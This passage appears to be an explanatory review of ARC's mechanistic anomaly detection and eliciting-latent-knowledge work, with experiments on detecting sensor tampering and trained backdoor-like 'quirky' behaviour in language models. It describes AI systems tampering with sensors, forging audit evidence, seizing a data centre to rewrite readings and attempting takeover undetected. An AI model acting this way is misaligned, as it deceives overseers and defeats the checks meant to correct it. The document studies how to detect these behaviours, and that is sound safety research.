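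This proposal works better for obfuscation than for primality. If training first learns a plain structure and later obscures it, a record of training can preserve the plain version. But if the model learns the Fermat test directly, the record will contain nothing about Rabin-Miller, because the model never learned it. Even for obfuscation, the proposal is at an early stage. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

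### What else would fail

If tampering has no efficient discriminator, mechanistic anomaly detection can't catch it. Christiano argues that most other approaches to alignment would fail too. The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge looked for a better training loss, but no loss can help if there is no efficient honest reporter for gradient descent to find. Interpretability could supply a discriminator that training doesn't reward, but if no efficient one exists, understanding the network better won't produce one.

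Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, doesn't avoid the problem either. If the best plans come from an opaque predictor, the debaters must either use it without being able to tell why its plans look good, or do without it. Christiano thinks the likely result may be a system that is less capable than its rivals, not one that tampers. But a large enough gap in capability could still be catastrophic unless developers coordinate, because careful developers would fall behind. He makes a similar argument about research on how training shapes a model's values. If planning with a predictor is an effective way to make decisions, training may produce a model that does this internally and is also unable to tell tampering from success.

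The argument applies only if planning with a sophisticated predictor is the best way to act competently and all sophisticated predictors have the flaw. If an equally good predictor separated the mechanisms, developers could use that one. Christiano also thinks the problem might stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. Even if the conjecture is false, tampering in particular might still be detectable. The commenter who separated existence from findability suspected that the existence claim is false in general but true for tampering, and hoped that researchers could exploit whatever makes tampering special.

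### Three fallbacks

ARC considers what to do if the conjecture fails. Developers could try to make tampering harder than the intended task. They would add more sensors, study how each could fail, and use AI systems to help defend them. They would only have to judge whether a particular record of actions and observations could result from tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious, so they wouldn't need a sensor that reliably detects a robot rebellion. They could also watch for plans that create another agent to do the tampering.

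One commenter suggested putting a tag inside the diamond that uses a cryptographic secret to continually prove its identity to the camera. A thief would have to extract the secret or reroute the exchange between two frames. This would make the camera much harder to fool, but the predictor might treat "the sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a file in a data centre. An AI that seized the data centre could then rewrite the file, regardless of any protections inside the vault. Christiano considers this dependence on how the predictor generalises a major weakness. He is also frightened by a world in which the most capable AI systems all "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power prevents them. Still, hardening the sensors is the fallback that developers could start on with the least new theory.

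A less demanding aim is to build sensors that nobody can fool by accident. Random actions would then almost never lead to tampering, so a planner would be dangerous only if some part of it proposed actions with an elevated chance of tampering. Christiano hopes that this part would have to distinguish tampering from honest work, even if the predictor doesn't. Primality gives some support for this, because someone who tests random numbers could pick a Carmichael number without realising it, but someone who builds one deliberately, for example by multiplying 7, 13 and 19 to get 1729, knows from its factors that it isn't prime.

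The hope may fail for real plans, because a proposer might also find successful actions without distinguishing why they succeed. Christiano considers this the main obstacle. Another objection is that there is always a simple action that leads to tampering, namely building a second AI that tries to tamper. A planner might stumble on this action however good the sensors are. Christiano answers that the second AI would still have to tamper deliberately, so whatever detects deliberate tampering should work on it too. This helps only if people can examine the second AI, or the first AI's model of it.

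Developers could also assume that the AI "knows what's going on" and then check the assumption. They would need a definition of knowledge, a method that catches any tampering the AI knows about, and evidence that the AI understands its situation well enough to know. Christiano suggests that cases like the Fermat test may be possible only because being prime lacks interesting internal structure, whereas a diamond has a position and a history and reflects light. An AI that understands these mechanically might have to represent a fake differently. A commenter made a similar argument that a physics simulation produces a causal account of events, so only a very strange set of heuristics could forecast tampering without revealing it. Christiano agreed that such a model sounds bizarre and that researchers should be able to rule it out somehow.

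Of the fallbacks, this is probably the most realistic picture of how a good predictor works, but it is also the vaguest. Christiano himself warns against concluding that alignment hasn't failed when an AI disempowers people without "knowing" it, because a concept as vague as knowledge can hide any failure that researchers don't understand. A rougher option is to monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening in the world, and treat growing difficulty as a warning.

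### ARC's position in 2026

By 2026, ARC was working mainly on other problems. Winer lists five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. It lacks a well-defined conjecture and is "mostly on the back burner". Speaking only for himself, Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

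ARC is focusing on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any architecture, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure, which the advice collected during training is meant to account for. ARC would then estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate.

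In *returning to arc*, Christiano splits this programme into two bets that resemble existence and findability. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and expects it to be the bottleneck. ARC can't yet fully explain even the tiny networks in its AlgZoo collection. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports a similar estimate from October, closer to 10 percent than 50.

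Those goals don't include telling a good cause from a bad one. In the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano described how far one might get without being able to do that. People could use the estimator to find the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also fool the investigators. They could then estimate what a tougher investigation would reveal, in which they shut down all the AI systems at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks this ability would provide most of what he wants but still be "far from bulletproof". At some point, researchers would have to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes the usual observations. He has ideas about why that should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

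## What experiments on language models have found

To test mechanism distinction on a real model, researchers need an output that can have either a normal or an abnormal cause. They give a detector examples with the normal cause, then check whether it can pick out new cases where the same output has the abnormal cause.

In ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano suggested cases that arise naturally in language models. One is the story character who gets a factual question wrong. In another, the model writes that one event happened at 12:03 pm and a second at 12:04 pm. The model may be treating the events as a minute apart, or treating the second as due almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

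It is hard to know which mechanism produced an output in a natural case, so it is also hard to check the detector's answers. Christiano suggests a cleaner test, in which researchers plant the abnormal mechanism themselves. They train a model to behave normally on clean data but give a chosen output when the input contains a hidden trigger. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the detector must recognise when it produced the output. The test could be demanding if the defenders had to commit to a detector before an attacker chose the backdoor.

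Christiano thought such problems were better research targets than ELK itself, because researchers could find hard cases of anomaly detection in existing models, but not hard cases of ELK. Even in toy versions of the vault, he saw very little reason for training to favour the human simulator, so he thought simply training a reporter should work. A detector could therefore pass all these tests and still fail on a model that understands much more than its overseers.

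### Tampering in a Python vault

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets for detecting sensor tampering. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees in training. The measurements always match the truth in the *trusted* set but may not in the *untrusted* set. An example whose measurements all look good is a *real positive* if the desired outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

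Each text in the vault dataset is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that initially contains a Diamond object. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. The program then measures whether the shiniest item is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The true answer is whether a Diamond object is still in the list. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints "Diamond". The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive.

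Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy action templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones. The 5,000 trusted training examples use only easy templates, and the diamond survives in half of these examples. The 20,000 untrusted examples use both kinds of template. Of these examples, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three bad measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree. A language model with 350 million parameters first learns to predict the measurements, and the detectors build on this predictor.

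A detector's score is its real-versus-fake AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the fakes higher.

The simplest baselines fine-tune the model to predict whether all the measurements look good, using either the trusted examples alone or all the examples, and take its confidence as the score. The best technique on most of the datasets, *probing for evidence of tampering*, relies on the idea that failed tampering leaves the sensors in disagreement. It has three steps:

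1. Freeze the trained predictor and record its internal activations on each example.
2. Train a probe (here, a linear classifier that reads the activations) to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.
3. Apply the probe to examples where every measurement looks good, and treat those that resemble the disagreements as fake.

The probe scored 0.93 on the vault dataset, although its training data included no successful tampering. *Dirtiness probing*, which trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones without labels for which untrusted ones are fake, scored 0.91. All the untrusted examples are somewhat unfamiliar, but the fakes may be more so.

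*Exclusion fine-tuning* scored 0.89. It trains the whole model further, but when training the output that predicts whether all the measurements look good, it leaves out the untrusted examples where they do. This is meant to make that output depend on the model's internal estimate of whether the diamond is there, and not on its separate clues that each sensor has been rigged. But a simpler version of the training scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that exclusion fine-tuning works for this reason.

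Four techniques, including these three, beat the simple baselines. It is less clear how close they come to the ceiling, a probe trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues write in their results that none comes close, but write in their summary of the datasets that four do.

Roger and colleagues also checked whether the detectors would recognise new forms of tampering. Each version of the dataset left out a quarter of the hard templates, and the detectors did about as well on those as on the ones they had seen. But the scores barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, so the model may mostly have been finding patterns in the data rather than using what it knew about code. Because people wrote all the templates, some of those patterns may have little to do with tampering in general.

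The test's validation set also excludes examples in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. These made up half of the generated data. A score of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence about whether the detector would raise a false alarm over a safe diamond in a vault with rigged sensors.

To use a detector, developers must also choose a cut-off score. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for the fakes and one for the real positives, and chose a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes. The two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The researchers warn that choosing a cut-off this way may be harder on real data, where the scores could form several clusters.

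### Less tidy measurements

Results on the other three datasets were worse.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | How they can mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | Whether an auditor would find that an AI had made its target profit | The AI forges the evidence | Three probing techniques beat the baselines but fall well short of the ceiling |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has three features that one instruction would add | Other instructions add similar features | Two probing techniques beat the baselines but fall short of the ceiling |
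| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A wrong program passes all of them | No technique beats the baselines |

In the stories, the auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the true answers. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the model's activations contained the information needed to predict them. But probes trained only to predict the measurements on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the hard, untrusted ones, so what they had learned tended to give the wrong answer there.

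The best technique relies on disagreement between tests as evidence of tampering. In the programs dataset it is not evidence of tampering, because an ordinary bug can also make a program pass some tests and fail others. For example, one function is supposed to add two numbers but returns twice the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 without any tampering. The predictor was also weak on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests. Roger and colleagues don't know whether the techniques failed because of a real weakness or because the datasets don't resemble real tampering closely enough.

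They expect that a reliable tampering detector would let people oversee AI systems on many tasks, if people can measure the results well when there is no tampering. One reviewer of the benchmark doubted that such measurements exist for most important tasks. Good measurements are relatively easy to get in programming, but even there a wrong program can pass a short list of tests.

Asking a capable chat model for the truth would solve at least some of these tasks, though it may not solve future ones. Roger and colleagues got the true answers for the stories this way. They fine-tuned smaller models because they expect asking to fail when a model understands a situation better than people do. Such a model would probably behave like the human simulator. The researchers also used fixed examples, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors.

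### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained an abnormal mechanism into models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 34 = 59 and accepts 25 + 34 = 69. Fine-tuning 8 base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

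Their anomaly detector learns only from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. At each layer of the model, a probe learns to predict the right answer from the activations. The outputs of all these probes form a list of numbers, x. The detector calculates the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. It then gives each new question a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

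√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

This measures how far x is from the average, relative to the normal variation. For example, if two probes nearly always agree, a question on which they disagree gets a high score even if neither output is unusual by itself.

Mallen and colleagues tested whether the score could separate Bob's hardest questions from Alice's, so difficulty alone couldn't distinguish them. With logistic regression, a common type of probe, the average AUROC was 0.94. The AUROC was 1 on four of the five arithmetic tasks and 0.999 on judging whether a review is positive. The lowest AUROCs were 0.78 on book authors, 0.83 on science questions and 0.85 on capital cities. On those three tasks, the models didn't behave very differently for Alice and Bob, so there was less to detect.

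Mallen and colleagues also used probes as reporters. The best type, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, had an AUROC of 0.79 for the true answer. This recovered 75% of the gap between probes that followed Bob's mistakes and probes that followed the truth in Alice's prompts. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Ordinary training could therefore produce a fairly honest reporter if the right layer was chosen. This fits Christiano's view that models of this period posed no hard cases of ELK.

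### Changing the names

Johnston and colleagues pointed out that every trusted prompt in the anomaly test contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt without it. Such a detector would be recognising unusual inputs, without necessarily detecting any difference in how the model handled the question.

They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They trained the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with 12 other names of each type. With this change, the score of a Mahalanobis detector on the activations of Mistral 7B fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks it fell a lot. Some of the success in 2023 may therefore have come from the name.

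Johnston and colleagues then tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some used the activations directly, some used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, and some used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are.

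These detectors all make statistical comparisons with trusted data. None of them uses a heuristic explanation, whereas ARC's procedure would. Their failures therefore don't refute ARC's proposal, and their successes support it only indirectly.

The table gives the AUROC for each task, first averaged over the detectors and then for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
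|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Is a city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Is a science answer correct? | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

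The scores in the "best" columns are somewhat higher than developers could expect in practice, because without labelled anomalies they wouldn't know which detector to choose. Some of the low scores are also misleading, because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions about hemispheres, implication and science, so the detectors had little to detect. In the science task, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data, a shift that Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended.

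The detectors' poor results on the reviews are harder to explain. Llama did learn to answer the reviews differently for the two groups, yet the average detector was close to guessing. On modular addition, Mistral's behaviour differed little between the groups, but the detectors did well. In general, a larger difference in behaviour made detection easier but didn't guarantee it.

One comparison comes close to the ideal test, in which the same output has two different causes. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the model should give the same output for both groups of names. On these questions, the Mahalanobis detector on activations scored 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama, slightly better than when the answers differed, so it can't have relied on the answer alone. It may still have been detecting the type of name, since the model has to represent this to determine which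 way to answer.

Detectors also did better with access to the test data. Among those that saw only trusted data, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Those that could also study the unlabelled test examples reached 0.94 and 0.79. Developers could collect such examples to reduce a frequent, mild problem over time, but they wouldn't have them in time to catch a dangerous output the first time it occurred. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may already help where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

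Trying more detectors based on activations probably won't help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts unfamiliar autoencoder features. These detectors seem to draw the same distinctions, and they do well mainly when the activations for the two groups of names already form separate clusters. Scores from detectors based on each part's effect on the answer correlated at only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector's. These detectors were worse overall, but in some cases they did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two types did not improve detection.

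Anomalies were generally harder to detect in Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues don't know whether training on more text makes detection harder or whether these two models just happen to differ. But earlier work they cite found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.
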